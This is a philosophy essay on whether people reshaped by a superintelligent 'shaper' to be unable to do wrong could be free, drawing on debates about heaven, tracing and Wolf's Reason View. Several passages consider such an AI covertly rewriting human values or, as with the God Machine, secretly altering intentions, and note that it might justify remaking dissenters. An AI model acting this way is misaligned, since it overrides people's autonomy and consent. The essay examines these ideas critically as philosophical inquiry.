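Howsepian (2008), in *What's So Good about Libertarian Free Will?*, argues that people can be as good as possible only if they can refrain from evil. As Cowan explains the argument, nobody can intend not to do something she knows is impossible for her. If Mara knows that she cannot do wrong, she never refrains from it, and so she does fewer good things than someone who can refrain. Howsepian was arguing against compatibilist freedom, but his argument would also apply to Cowan's proposal. Cowan replies that a person refrains from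 an evil act if she understands that it is evil and chooses not to do it because it is evil. On this account Mara can refrain from hiding the defect, but a libertarian still cannot call her refraining free if her character made it inevitable.

Joshua Rasmussen objects that love is worth less when the person who receives it has caused it. In his example, Sally gives her husband Sam a love potion and he buys her flowers. Cowan answers with a version in which Sam is so kind for so long that Sally feels compelled to buy him daffodils, and her gift doesn't seem to be worth less as a result. But Sam's kindness gives her a reason to love him. A shaper that simply made Mara find wrongdoing repugnant would be closer to the potion.

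Choices among goods could also be trivial. Simon Kittle raised this problem about heaven, where someone might only have to decide whether to worship by playing the harp or singing in the choir. Hoque (2025), in *The realm of enhanced agency*, answers that such choices could be very valuable if the range of goods were wide enough for people to develop by choosing among them. On earth, even people who could only do good would have many serious choices to make, such as whom to help first.

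### Making wrongdoing rare

A libertarian who thinks that people must be able to do wrong can still allow a shaper to make wrongdoing unlikely. If each choice has the same probability *p* of going wrong, independently of the others, the probability that *n* choices all go right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 morally significant choices has about a 37% chance of getting them all right. If *p* is 1 in a million, that chance rises to about 99.9%.

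Even with a 1 in a million chance of doing wrong in each choice, though, 8 billion people making 1,000 choices each would commit about 8 million wrongs. Roughly one person in a thousand would do wrong, nearly always just once. For a 50% chance that nobody ever did wrong, the shaper would have to lower the risk to about 1 in 11.5 trillion per choice.

Real choices are not independent, since one lie often leads to another and a mistake in the shaper's method could affect everyone it altered. With the same average risk, the expected total would still be 8 million, but the wrongs might be concentrated in a few people or a single disaster. Mackie asked for people who never do wrong, so this outcome would not satisfy him. It would still be much better than the present, especially if most of the remaining wrongs were small.

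A libertarian might object that such a small chance of doing wrong does not count as freedom, because Mara's desires would settle almost everything she did. But ordinary decent people already seem to have a similarly small chance of committing serious wrongs. The chance that a conscientious engineer will poison a colleague to get a promotion may be far below one in a million, and few people would think her less free for that. The libertarian can answer that the engineer became that sort of person partly through earlier choices that could easily have gone the other way, whereas the shaper set Mara's odds for her.

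## Heaven: people who are free and can no longer sin

In traditional Christian teaching, the redeemed (the people God has saved) have free will in heaven but can no longer sin, a condition theologians call impeccability. A libertarian who believes this already accepts that someone can be free and also guaranteed to do good, at least in heaven. How she explains this matters for Mara, because the explanation may or may not apply to someone a superintelligence has altered.

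### Four claims that conflict

Many theists accept all four of these claims:

1. The redeemed are free.
2. The redeemed cannot sin.
3. To be free, a person must be able to sin.
4. Freedom is valuable enough to justify God in allowing the evil on earth.

The first three claims contradict one another. A theist could resolve the contradiction by saying that the redeemed are not free, but this is hard to reconcile with the fourth claim. If freedom is worth all the cruelty in history, a heaven without it lacks something of enormous value, and heaven is supposed to be better than earth.

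Cushing, in *Evil, Freedom and Heaven*, turns the conflict into a dilemma for the free will defence, which requires that freedom brings evil with it and is valuable enough to justify that evil. If people in heaven are free and do no evil, then freedom does not have to bring evil, and if they are not free, then the best kind of life does not need freedom. Cushing assumes that free people will inevitably do some evil, which is more than Plantinga claimed. But the weaker claim that God cannot guarantee the good conduct of free people runs into the same problem, because good conduct is guaranteed in heaven.

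Nagasawa, Oppy and Trakakis (2004) argue in *Salvation in Heaven?* that heaven creates serious difficulties for anyone who answers the problem of evil by appealing to free will. Compatibilists can reject the third claim. The difficulty is greatest for libertarians who told Mackie that not even God could ensure that free people always choose well. The philosopher Michael Martin put Mackie's question to them again by asking why God, if he could make a world that includes heaven, didn't make one that is heavenly throughout.

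Kittle's *Some Problems of Heavenly Freedom* (2018) distinguishes four problems that are easily confused. They arise from God's own freedom, the need to praise the redeemed for not sinning, the need to say that the redeemed freely refrain from sinning, and the free will defence. Kittle sees little reason to expect a single feature of heavenly freedom to solve all four, because they come from different commitments. A superintelligence does not face the problem about the free will defence, because it did not create the world and has no history of evil to justify. The problems about praise and about freely refraining apply to Mara as much as to the saints.

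### Giving up freedom or sinlessness

Sennett (1999), in *Is There Freedom in Heaven?*, explains why theists cannot comfortably give up the first claim, that people in heaven are free. If God may leave freedom out of heaven, he could have left it out of earth too and prevented all the evil that people do. Theists also expect to be basically the same people in heaven as on earth, and losing their freedom would be a very deep change.

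The philosopher John Donnelly gives up the second claim instead. He thinks that the redeemed can still sin and that God evicts those who do. Pawl and Timpe (2009) answer in *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven* with an argument from Augustine. If two people have the same joys, the one who knows she will never lose them is happier than the one who might lose them. So a heaven that people can lose is not a state of ultimate happiness. This argument has much less force against a superintelligence that leaves people able to do wrong, because a reformed humanity doesn't need to be as happy as possible.

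A cleverer compromise is that the redeemed can sin but never will. God knows what each of them would freely do in any situation, and he puts them only in situations where they would freely do right. Pawl and Timpe compare this to a man called Smith, who is prone to adultery. His wife knows exactly which circumstances would lead him astray and keeps him out of them. Smith stays faithful, but being kept out of those circumstances does not make him a perfected husband.

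A shaper could treat Mara the same way, by ensuring she never discovers a defect in a week when she needs the money. Her record would be spotless, but her character would be as bad as before. That rules the method out for heaven, which is supposed to perfect people. The objection is weaker for someone who wants only good conduct and freedom, since Smith's fidelity still seems free. In practice, though, a superintelligence would have to manage her circumstances for the rest of her life, relying on fallible predictions.

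### The compatibilist answer

Cowan (2011) argues in *Compatibilism and the Sinlessness of the Redeemed in Heaven* that compatibilism removes the problem, because the redeemed want only what is good and freely do what they want. Pawl and Timpe agree that this works if compatibilism is true, but object that theists who accept compatibilism must give up the free will defence.

Cowan replied that theists can manage without that defence, because they can say that God allows evil for some greater good without saying that the good is libertarian freedom. He also argued that a God who causes evil, as compatibilists may have to believe, is no worse than one who allows it. In *Heavenly Freedom*, Pawl and Timpe (2013) answered that free will is by far the most popular candidate for the greater good, so a theist who loses it has a harder problem than before. Cowan stood by both his own defence and his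 criticisms in *God, Heavenly Freedom, and Evil*.

This dispute is about the problem compatibilism creates for theists, which a superintelligence does not face. On Cowan's account, if the shaper has made Mara want only what is good, she seems as free as the saints, though compatibilists who think freedom depends on a person's history will disagree.

### A character that one's own choices formed

Sennett tries to keep all the benefits of libertarian freedom while allowing that the redeemed cannot do otherwise. He distinguishes two ways in which the past can determine an event:

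- An event is remotely determined if the laws of nature and the state of the world at any earlier time you pick, however distant, entail that it will happen.
- An event is proximately determined if the laws and the state of the world immediately before it entail that it will happen.

Every remotely determined event is also proximately determined, but the reverse is not true. Suppose nothing settled in advance whether Mara would become honest, and she became so honest that she could not hide a defect. The state of her mind this morning then guarantees that she will report the defect, although the state of the world before her birth did not. Sennett accepts the Consequence Argument but points out that it rules out only free acts that are remotely determined.

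He finds it natural to call some proximately determined acts free. Martin Luther supposedly told the authorities at Worms that he could not renounce his writings, and his refusal seems free partly because it came so firmly from his character. But acting from one's character is not enough to make an act free. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the government manufactures citizens who want exactly the lives it has planned for them, and Huxley meant readers to see them as unfree even though they act from their characters.

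So the character itself must have the right origin, and Sennett asks what that could be. If earlier events determined the character, we can follow their causes back until we reach either events before the person was born or her own undetermined free choices. Only an origin in such choices escapes the Consequence Argument. An honest person who no longer considers lying is free when she tells the truth if she chose honesty at critical points when she could have chosen otherwise. Philosophers call this "derivative freedom", and they call the search for its source in earlier choices "tracing".

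On this view, the redeemed are free in heaven because they formed their characters on earth, where they could have gone wrong, so God had to allow the possibility of evil there. Sennett defends calling them free by appealing to responsibility. Someone who is now rude purely from habit is still to blame if he built the habit through choices he controlled, and he could hardly be to blame if he were not free.

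Pawl and Timpe accept most of this but think Sennett's heaven is too rigid because everything in it is determined. They argue that a person's character affects what she sees as a reason and how much weight she gives it, so it can rule out some acts without determining all the others. Neither philosopher could torture a child for a nickel, because neither sees the nickel as a reason to do it. A woman of good enough character could not rob a homeless shelter to pay for a holiday. In the same way, the redeemed cannot commit any sin, but they still have undetermined choices among good options, such as whether to pray for all their descendants or for one friend.

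They conclude from this that God could give someone a perfect character right now, but the person would not then be free. This conclusion applies directly to shapers. Martin's wholly heavenly world fails for the same reason. If God created a perfect copy of heaven from scratch, its inhabitants would resemble the redeemed in every internal respect but would not be free, because none of them would have formed the character that keeps them from sinning.

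Cowan objects that God is free and cannot sin, although God never went through a period of forming his character, and asks why human freedom should require such a history if God's does not. Pawl and Timpe reply that God has his character essentially and exists outside time, whereas human beings change and develop. This explains why God could not have a history of self-formation, but it does less to explain why a human being without one must be unfree.

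### Whether derivative freedom is freedom

Matheson (2017), in *Tracing and heavenly freedom*, grants that responsibility can derive from earlier choices but doubts that freedom can. In his example, Sally freely gets blind drunk, knowing that she may do something reckless, and then hits a child with her car. She is responsible for the injury because she is responsible for getting drunk. But it would be odd to say that she hit the child freely, since by then she had lost control. Matheson thinks the redeemed are in a similar position if they cannot turn from good to evil.

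Drink has disabled Sally's ability to see reasons and act on them, while the redeemed see reasons better than anyone, and this difference helps Pawl and Timpe. Luther is a closer comparison. Matheson answers that Luther may have meant only that he felt strongly, as a vegetarian usually does when she says that she can't eat meat. That is plausible for Luther, but it is harder to believe that a decent person merely feels strongly about torturing a child for a nickel.

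Matheson also argues that freedom is valuable because it lets people make up their minds and later change them. A slave contract is bad partly because nobody can get out of it, and a vote loses its point if it abolishes all future votes. In the same way, people who use their freedom to fix their characters permanently undermine whatever value their earlier choices had. If everybody's character eventually becomes fixed, then nobody ever has a valuable kind of freedom, and the free will defence fails. Matheson therefore prefers a heaven in which people can sin and lose their place, as Lucifer did.

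The comparison is weaker than it looks. A slave hands control of her life to a master, and voters who abolish elections hand power to a ruler, but a woman who has made herself incapable of cruelty has handed control to nobody. Losing an ability also doesn't seem to strip the value from having used it well for decades. Matheson's worry is stronger when a person might be mistaken about what is good. The redeemed supposedly make no such mistakes, but Mara could spend years training herself to follow a bad rule, and she would then need to be able to change her mind.

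Cushing doubts that early choices can make the redeemed free, as tracing requires. The libertarian philosopher Robert Kane, whose theory resembles Sennett's, describes a businesswoman who is torn between stopping to help someone and hurrying to a meeting. Nothing determines which she does, but she has her own reasons for either and will accept either as hers. Kane thinks that such choices form the self. To Cushing they look like mental coin tosses, and a character that came from coin tosses is not obviously more one's own than one that came from God. This is the familiar worry that undetermined choices are random, and it leaves the claim that the redeemed are free no more secure than the claim that their early choices were.

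### Eartha, Celeste and children who die young

Cushing tests tracing with two people who arrive in heaven at the same moment with identical characters. Eartha formed hers through choices on earth, while God has just created Celeste with the same apparent memories. They adore God for the same reasons and feel the same joy. Cushing finds it unbelievable that only Eartha's love is free, as Sennett holds, when no examination of either woman could reveal which one she is.

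Sennett could answer that many facts depend on history. For example, a perfect copy of your sister made by a machine would not be your sister. Cushing agrees that identity depends on history but denies that freedom does. He thinks that if your sister died and the copy lived on, the copy would act as freely as your sister would have. Readers' intuitions will differ here, and they tend to follow the theory of freedom each reader already holds.

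The case of young children is harder to dismiss, because many theists believe that heaven contains a great many of them. A baby who dies has made no choices that could form her character. On Sennett's view, she therefore spends eternity without freedom, as Celeste does. Cushing calls such children "Little Angel Automatons". A theist might reply that they grow up and form their characters between death and heaven. But if people can do that after death, it is unclear why anyone had to live and suffer on earth.

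Brown (2015), in *Making the Best Even Better*, raises the same difficulty from within Catholicism, which teaches that baptised children who die before the age of reason go straight to heaven. Brown amends Pawl and Timpe's account so that these children can make free choices with moral weight. Brown counts a choice as morally weighty if it is between a better and a worse option, or if it expresses the person's good or bad character, even when the options are equally good. For example, a merciful woman who can help either the sick or the poor makes a morally weighty choice either way.

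The children can make choices of this sort in heaven without having formed their own characters. But Brown says that their basic love of God is not a free choice, even derivatively, whereas Saint Paul's is derivatively free because his earlier choices contributed to it. To save the free will defence, Brown suggests that friendship, unlike the bond between father and son, requires both sides to enter it freely. Children who never had the chance are perfectly happy, but people who chose God on earth are even happier.

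Brown's amendment softens the verdict on a shaped person. Someone who did nothing to form her goodness can still act freely in many ways, and her choices can express real virtue, but she has no freedom over whether she is good at all.

### Completing an unfinished character

Hardly anyone dies with a perfect character. Nagasawa and his co-authors, in a passage that Pawl and Timpe quote, find it implausible that anybody's character at death makes evil choices logically impossible, or that anyone's character is entirely the product of her own libertarian choices. Cushing makes a related point with two women, Mary, who has saintly inclinations from birth, and Jezebel, who has terrible ones. Even if they make exactly the same free choices, Mary may end up with a perfect character and Jezebel without one.

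Pawl and Timpe suggest that people go on forming their characters in purgatory, the state in which, according to Catholic teaching, the saved are purified before they enter heaven. In Sennett's account, God supplies at death whatever is still missing from the good character a person has tried to form through her own choices. By spending her life trying to become good, she has in effect given God permission to do this.

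According to *In the Beatific Vision, Both Freedom and Necessity* (Noia, 2018), the philosopher Luke Henderson thinks a single free choice to let God take responsibility for one's future character could be enough for tracing. Noia adds that some people seem to be saved by converting on their deathbeds, with no time left to practise virtue. Whether a single request can authorise such a large change is partly a question about consent.

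Noia and Brown also draw on Aquinas, who thought that the redeemed cannot sin because they see God clearly. The sight satisfies every desire, so it leaves them no motive to turn away, whatever their character was like before. A superintelligence has nothing comparable to show people. It could give Mara a vivid understanding of what the defect will do to the product's users, but she would still want her bonus.

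### Mara overnight, and Mara after twenty years

According to the tracing view, humans reshaped so that they can no longer do wrong would be free in doing right only if their own earlier choices, which could have gone the other way, helped to form the character that now rules out wrongdoing.

Suppose the shaper rewrites Mara's character on Tuesday night. On Wednesday she sees no reason to hide the defect, and she reports it. Pawl and Timpe say that a free person who cannot sin must have had an earlier time when she was free and could sin. Mara did, since on Monday she was free and planned to leave the defect out. But they also say that the person must have used that earlier freedom to form her new character, and Mara did not. Her honesty on Wednesday is no more her own than Celeste's love of God is Celeste's. Mara may still choose freely whether to call her boss before she files the report.

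According to Noia, a person who cannot help refraining from some act has the right kind of control if her character traits determine her restraint and she could have prevented those traits from developing by choosing differently earlier. Suppose a shaper rewrites only people who have already hidden a defect. Mara freely hid one in March, so she could have avoided the rewriting by being honest then. If being rewritten counts as developing a character, she meets the condition, and her honesty now counts as free because she was once dishonest. A better version would require that her choices helped to build the trait, not merely that they triggered somebody else's decision to install it.

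Now suppose nobody rewrites Mara. Twenty years ago she started reporting small faults, even though this made her life harder, and sometimes she lost her nerve and kept quiet. Each time she could have done the opposite. By now she is as incapable of hiding a dangerous defect as Pawl and Timpe are of torturing a child for a nickel. On the tracing view, her report this afternoon is free although she could not have done otherwise. A shaper might have helped by finding her honest colleagues or a fair-minded boss, as long as it left the choices to her.

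This route is slow and may fail. Another engineer with the same colleagues and boss might have spent those twenty years becoming a better liar. If the shaper had guaranteed that everyone would become honest, their choices along the way would not have been free in the sense that tracing requires. The shaper could still limit the harm, because a person can form her character through choices about small things. Mara needed to be able to lie about a late invoice, but perhaps she never needed to be able to lie about a faulty brake.

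The shaper could also combine the two methods by making honesty easier for Mara overnight while leaving her able to conceal. The shaper would influence her first report a lot, but that report and the next would still be her own undetermined choices. If honesty later became fixed in her, she would have helped to fix it. She could not have done so if the overnight change had made concealment impossible.

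The hardest case is one in which Mara has practised honesty for nineteen years and still weakens when the bonus is very large, until the shaper removes that last weakness in one night. Sennett requires only that a person's undetermined choices formed her character "at least in part", and he allows God to complete a character whose direction is already clear. By that standard, Mara is probably free when she turns down the large bonus. Someone who practised for a week and left the rest to the shaper might also be free by that standard, unless it also matters how much of her character she formed herself.

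## Being unable to do wrong as a higher kind of freedom

According to the tracing view, an inability to do wrong counts against a person's freedom unless her own earlier choices helped produce it. An older tradition holds that the inability itself makes her freer. If this tradition is right, a shaper that made Mara unable to hide a defect might have increased her freedom.

### Augustine's stages

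Augustine, a bishop and theologian who died in 430, thought that human freedom passes through stages. God first made people able either to sin or not to sin, and they sinned. In *The Enchiridion*, Augustine compares this to suicide, because a man must be alive to kill himself but cannot bring himself back to life. In the same way, people used their free will to destroy it, and without God's help they are now unable not to sin. In heaven they will be unable to sin.

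Augustine calls the saints' inability to sin the greatest freedom of all. He argues that nobody can want to be miserable, yet we don't conclude that our wills are unfree, so being unable to want to sin will not make the saints' wills unfree either. In *City of God*, he adds that God cannot sin, and asks whether anyone would therefore say that God is not free.

The comparison works only if sin has no more appeal than misery does. Mara is not attracted to misery, but she is attracted to a bonus. Augustine expects the saints to have lost all delight in sinning. A shaper that left Mara longing for the bonus and only stopped her from acting on that longing would not put her in their condition.

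Augustine accepts that the saints' inability to sin comes from outside them. God is unable to sin by nature, while human beings receive the inability as a gift. The first freedom, being able to refrain from sin, is for acquiring merit, and the last, being unable to sin, is for enjoying the reward. This suggests that someone who began with the last freedom would be very free but would have earned nothing. In *A Treatise on rebuke and grace*, Augustine says the first freedom was still a real blessing, and he thinks God kept to this order to show how good it is and how much better the last is. Mackie could reply that this demonstration allowed a great deal of avoidable evil if God could have started with the better condition.

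### Anselm on the power to sin

The eleventh-century theologian Anselm, in *On Free Will*, has a teacher and a student look for a definition of freedom. The student starts with the common one, the ability to sin or not to sin. The teacher objects that God and the good angels are free and cannot sin. Their freedom differs from ours, but the word must have the same definition in both cases, just as "animal" has one definition for every kind of animal. Anselm then argues that the power to sin is no part of freedom:

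1. Someone who is as she ought to be, and cannot lose that state, is freer than someone who can lose it.
2. Sinning is always wrong and harmful to the sinner.
3. So a will that cannot fall into sin is freer than one that can.
4. So adding the power to sin to a will makes it less free.
5. So the power to sin is neither freedom nor a part of it.

Nearly all of the argument depends on its first step. The student says at first that a will capable of both right and wrong seems freer, and he gives this up too quickly. Someone who cannot lose a good thing is more secure, but she may not be freer. A gambler in prison cannot lose her savings at the casino, but nobody would say that prison has freed her. Anselm could answer that prison restrains the gambler from outside while she still wants to gamble, and that he is talking about a will without that desire. This answer is reasonable, but it relies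 on an idea of freedom that the student did not start with.

Anselm defines freedom as the power to keep uprightness of will for its own sake, where an upright will is one that wills what it ought to. Klima notes in *The Primal Choice* that this may seem odd to modern readers, who usually think of freedom as a choice between at least two courses of action. For Anselm, someone can have this power without being able to use it. A person with good eyes has the power to see a mountain even when no mountain is in front of her. Likewise, sinners who have abandoned an upright will are still free because they could keep it if they had it, although only God can give it back to them.

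The words "for its own sake" rule out some cases. A dog that loves its young wills as it ought to, but Anselm says it does so merely by nature, so it lacks this freedom. Someone who keeps her will upright for money isn't using this freedom either. A shaper might find it easy to make Mara like the dog, devoted to the people who use the product but unable to say why their safety matters. She would then want the right thing and do it without being free in Anselm's sense.

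Anselm also argues that not even God can take away an upright will. A person with an upright will wills what God wants her to will, so to remove it God would have to want her not to will what he wants her to will, which is a contradiction. This argument does not rule out removal by a superintelligence whose wishes differ from God's. Anselm thought that no other power could take uprightness away without the person's consent, because a temptation can only offer her something she wants more, but he did not consider a power that could change what she wants.

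### Luther and the unthinkable

Luther's supposed declaration that he could do no other has led modern philosophers to a similar idea without the theology. In a passage from *Elbow Room* (1984) quoted on the website OnlySky, Daniel Dennett observes that Luther was not trying to escape responsibility. In another passage, which Fischer and Ravizza quote in *When the Will is Free*, Dennett says Luther could do no other because his mind was working well. Luther was sane, and he saw the situation so clearly that he would have had to be mad to do anything else.

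Frankfurt called this kind of inability "volitional necessity". A person under volitional necessity has the strength, skill and opportunity to do something but cannot bring herself to do it. Unlike the unwilling addict, she does not want to overcome what holds her back, because it comes from what she cares about most. Frankfurt therefore thought volitional necessity could be part of governing oneself.

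Volitional necessity can concern anything a person cares about, good or bad. If a shaper made it unthinkable for Mara to hide a defect, and she wholeheartedly accepted this, she would seem to be under volitional necessity. But she could be under it just as fully if the shaper had instead made it unthinkable for her to embarrass her employer.

### Wolf's asymmetry

Susan Wolf thinks the difference between good and bad is crucial. Her best-known example is JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, who was raised to share his father's values. As an adult he is cruel in the same way and approves of it. According to Russell's *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”* (2024), Wolf thinks JoJo is not responsible for his cruelty, even though he acts on his own values, because he cannot see what is wrong with them or correct them.

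Wolf also rejects the idea that a responsible person must be the ultimate source of her values. According to Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* (1992), Wolf thinks such a person would have to be able to choose on no basis even when a good one was available. *When the Will is Free* gives Wolf's examples of this ability. A man who had it could stand and watch a house burn with his son trapped inside, or get up one morning and punch a neighbour he likes. Wolf doubts that anyone sane could do these things, and sees no reason to want to be able to.

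In Susan Wolf's theory, the Reason View, the freedom that responsibility requires is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. This means being able to know what is right and to act on that knowledge.

Wolf first argued in *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980), and again in *Freedom within Reason* (1990), that a person must have been able to do otherwise to deserve blame, but not to deserve praise. On her view, both depend on the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. If Mara reports the defect because it endangers people, she is using that ability, whether or not she could have hidden the defect. If she hides it, she has the ability only if she could have reported it.

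Wolf supports the claim about praise with the example of a woman who sees a child drowning and jumps in without deliberating. She understands the situation so well, and her moral commitment is so strong, that she cannot do anything else. Fischer and Ravizza accept that she still deserves praise. In *Freedom and Reason*, Allen reports another of Wolf's examples, a man who is generous because he has learned from experience that generosity is good. People admire someone who could not hurt a fly or tell a lie, so Wolf thinks it would be absurd to demand that he be capable of meanness. But he earns no such credit if he is generous only to please his mother, because that is the wrong sort of reason.

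By contrast, some people do wrong and could not have done right, such as kleptomaniacs and people whose terrible childhoods have left them unable to care about others. Wolf thinks it would be a mistake to blame them.

Wolf also tries to show that people can deserve blame even if physics determines everything they do. She imagines God choosing the best possible world and wanting it to contain people whose psychology leaves their choices open. The world he chooses happens to consist of matter that obeys deterministic laws. In that world, a professor called Rose watches a film instead of marking exams. Physics makes it impossible for her to mark them that evening, but nothing in her psychological history rules it out. Wolf concludes that Rose could have done otherwise in the sense that matters for blame.

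### Wrongdoers who could not have done right

Fischer and Ravizza argue against the claim that people are to blame only if they could have done otherwise, using a case they call "Villain". Joe has decided to push a child off a pier. Max wants him to do it and has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that will force him to go through with it if he wavers. Joe never wavers, the device does nothing, and the child drowns. Joe could not have done otherwise, yet he is surely to blame.

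Wolf sometimes makes a narrower claim, that people do not deserve blame for bad acts that their own psychology makes inevitable. Fischer and Ravizza therefore change the case so that Max gives Joe an irresistible desire to push the child, which will take effect only if Joe begins to have doubts. Joe still acts on his original plan, and he still seems blameworthy. They suggest limiting the asymmetry to cases where whatever makes the act inevitable also brings it about. They say this version might be true, but that it implies nobody ever deserves blame if determinism is true and the Consequence Argument is sound.

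They do not think Rose's case removes this worry. Watching a film is so trivial that blaming her seems harmless. It is harder to blame a murderer when it was physically impossible for him not to pull the trigger. And if God had cared most about the physical arrangement of the world and had given Rose whatever psychology went with it, her abilities would have been exactly the same, so we cannot use God's priorities to decide which abilities matter.

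These are serious problems for a general theory of responsibility, but they matter less if a superintelligence succeeds in making people good, because no wrongdoers would be left to blame. Fischer and Ravizza agree with Wolf that someone who could not have done otherwise can deserve praise, and a defense of benevolent reshaping needs only that part of her view.

In *When the Will is Free*, Fischer and Ravizza question the reasoning behind some of Wolf's examples. They accuse Wolf and Dennett of wrongly inferring "anyone able to do this would be crazy" from "doing this would be crazy". They argue that being able to drink too much does not make someone a drunkard. If a magic ring gave you the power to choose anything, you would hear your conscience as clearly as before and would probably go on choosing sensibly. So Luther may have been able to recant but never used the ability. Fischer and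 Ravizza grant that some people cannot bring themselves to do certain things, such as torturing innocents, but deny that this is true of every act a person finds indefensible.

Their best evidence comes from Augustine, who stole some pears as a boy. He did not want the pears, and he later wrote that he had loved the wrongdoing itself. If people can do wrong because it is wrong, then showing Mara exactly why she should report the defect will not guarantee that she does. A shaper that wanted a guarantee would have to change how she responds to reasons as well as how clearly she sees them.

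### Whether the asymmetry is stable

Allen attacks the half of Wolf's view that Fischer and Ravizza accept. If bad values that JoJo did not choose take away his self-control, Allen asks why good values that the generous man did not choose don't take away his, since neither man is the source of what he does. Allen concludes that Wolf must either require alternatives for praise as well or stop requiring them for blame. Thomas Reid made a similar point about the Roman statesman Cato, whom an ancient author described as good because he could not be otherwise. Reid wrote that this, taken literally, praises Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was.

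Wolf can answer the charge of inconsistency, because she applies the same condition to everyone. JoJo lacks the ability to recognise good reasons and act on them, which the generous man has. Causes determine the reading on both a working pressure gauge and a jammed one, but only the working gauge responds to the pressure. This does not answer Reid, however, who wanted the person herself to be the source of her goodness. Someone who shares that demand will credit the generous man's conduct to his good upbringing.

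Allen also doubts, much as Matheson did about Luther, that good people are literally incapable of wrongdoing. Even a man who we say could not hurt a fly might do wrong if offered enough. That may be true of most people we describe this way, but it would not be true of people whom a superintelligence had made incapable of wrongdoing. The question here is whether such people could be free.

Allen answers these people with another of Anselm's works, *On the Fall of the Devil*, in which Anselm argues that if Satan had received only a will for uprightness, and no will for happiness that could conflict with it, his will would have been neither just nor unjust. So although Anselm thinks the power to sin is no part of freedom, he also thinks a creature needs a motive that could lead it astray if it is to become just. Allen adds that someone who had lost the will for happiness would have no motive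 when justice was not at stake. A shaper could address this second point by leaving Mara her ordinary wants and ensuring they never outweigh her honesty. But it could not address the first, because Anselm requires that the two wills be able to pull her in different directions.

Russell thinks Wolf's view still makes blame depend on luck. Rose got her abilities from an upbringing she did not choose, just as JoJo got his values, and her failure to mark the exams may have causes she knows nothing about, such as stress or lack of sleep. If people cannot be blamed for wrongdoing that is a matter of bad luck, Rose cannot be blamed either. Otherwise, Russell sees no need for Wolf's asymmetry. Wolf could then adopt R. Jay Wallace's simpler view that responsible people need only a general power to grasp moral reasons and act on them. A professional ballplayer who drops an easy catch has the general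 ability to make such catches, and we can fairly expect him to make this one, whether or not he could have caught that particular ball.

Few philosophers have accepted the asymmetry. Russell quotes the philosopher Gary Watson, who wrote in 2013 that he knew of only two adherents, Wolf and Dana Nelkin.

### What Wolf's view demands of a shaper

Wolf accepts that luck has a large role in making people free. According to Russell, she holds that to be free we need only be a certain way, even if we can't control whether we are. So she seems to disagree with the tracing view about the Mara whose character the shaper rewrites on Tuesday night. If Mara wakes on Wednesday understanding why the defect matters, and reports it for that reason, the Reason View gives no obvious ground for calling her unfree, even though she did nothing to become this way.

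Reliably doing the right thing is not enough for this kind of freedom. Fischer and Ravizza describe Martha, who rescues a drowning child because someone else has activated a device in her brain that controls her decisions. Martha does the right thing and cannot do otherwise, but they presume that she is not responsible for it. Wolf can agree, because the device produces the rescue whether or not Martha sees any reason for it. A device that only let Martha see how much danger the child was in, and left the decision to her, would be a harder case.

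The shaper could find out which kind of change it had made by varying Mara's reasons for reporting a defect. Suppose she learns that her test equipment was faulty and the product is safe. If she understands why the defect mattered, she will drop the report, but if she still insists on filing it, the shaper has given her a compulsion. The shaper should also worry if she reports defects mainly to please it, since she would then resemble the man who is generous for his mother's sake. Fischer and Ravizza describe Wolf as holding that reason often permits more than one right course. On that view, Mara should be able to recognise that a colleague who handles the same defect differently may also be right.

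The Reason View also makes Mara's freedom depend on whether the shaper is right about what is good. Suppose the shaper sincerely but wrongly believes that loyalty to one's firm matters more than the safety of strangers, and it changes Mara so that she cannot think otherwise. She will hide defects with a clear conscience. By Wolf's standard, she is as unfree as JoJo and no more to blame for what she does. The shaper's good intentions do not make her free, and neither does her approval of her new values, since JoJo approves of his too. Asking her whether she feels free would not reveal the mistake.

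Wolf thinks nobody has to decide what the good is. She assumes only that some values are better than others by standards that are not arbitrary, and she leaves room for many good ways to live. Her theory loses most of its point if there are no such standards. Even if they exist, a superintelligence could be wrong about them and use the theory to justify interfering with anyone who disagreed with it. Wolf says that slave owners of the 1850s and Nazis, like JoJo, are less than fully responsible because their societies encouraged their bad values. A superintelligence might judge most living people the same way and conclude that changing their minds would free them.

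Russell objects to treating even JoJo this way. Unlike a small child or an animal, JoJo can understand other people's values and why they condemn him, though he rejects those values. Russell therefore counts him as a responsible member of the moral community and thinks it wrong to see him only as someone to treat or train. Wolf could reply that JoJo's lack of freedom does not entitle anyone else to remake him. Her theory explains what would make him free, but a shaper would need a separate argument to show that it may make him free without asking him.

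A shaper that was unsure of its own values would also have reason to be careful about what it made unthinkable. JoJo is unfree because he cannot correct his values. If Mara can still examine the values the shaper gave her and reject them for good reasons, a mistake by the shaper need not make her unfree in the same way.

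## Stopping wrong decisions before they are carried out

A shaper unsure of its values could leave Mara's character alone and stop only the decisions that would do the most harm. Mackie asked why God does not do this when he sees people beginning to will wrongly. *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), by Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, philosophers who favour moral bioenhancement, describes an imaginary computer that stops such decisions.

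### How the God Machine works

Savulescu and Persson set their story in 2050. Scientists have learned to modify human embryos so that each neuron responds to invisible light from outside and gives off a signal when it fires. A worldwide network collects the signals and sends them to the God Machine, a computer that teaches and improves itself. The machine monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing.

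The machine intervenes only when the harm to a sentient being's interests would pass a certain threshold, so it ignores minor lies and infidelities. When someone intends to murder an innocent person, it waits until the murder would otherwise be inevitable, then changes the would-be murderer's mind. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, set this threshold because they think interfering with freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse, such as murder, torture or rape, can justify it.

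By 2050 the machine rarely intervenes, because people have also undergone moral enhancement, and their altruism and sense of justice are so strong that they hardly ever choose to do wrong. According to the 2012 paper, they can still choose autonomously to be moral, because the machine does nothing to anyone whose choices are acceptable.

The machine might not stop Mara. She doesn't intend to hurt anyone, and she half believes that the defect never will. A machine that looked only for murderous intentions would let her leave the defect out of the report. Persson and Savulescu allow that the machine might also prevent people from doing terrible things unintentionally, but to do that it would have to predict what the product will do as well as read Mara's mind.

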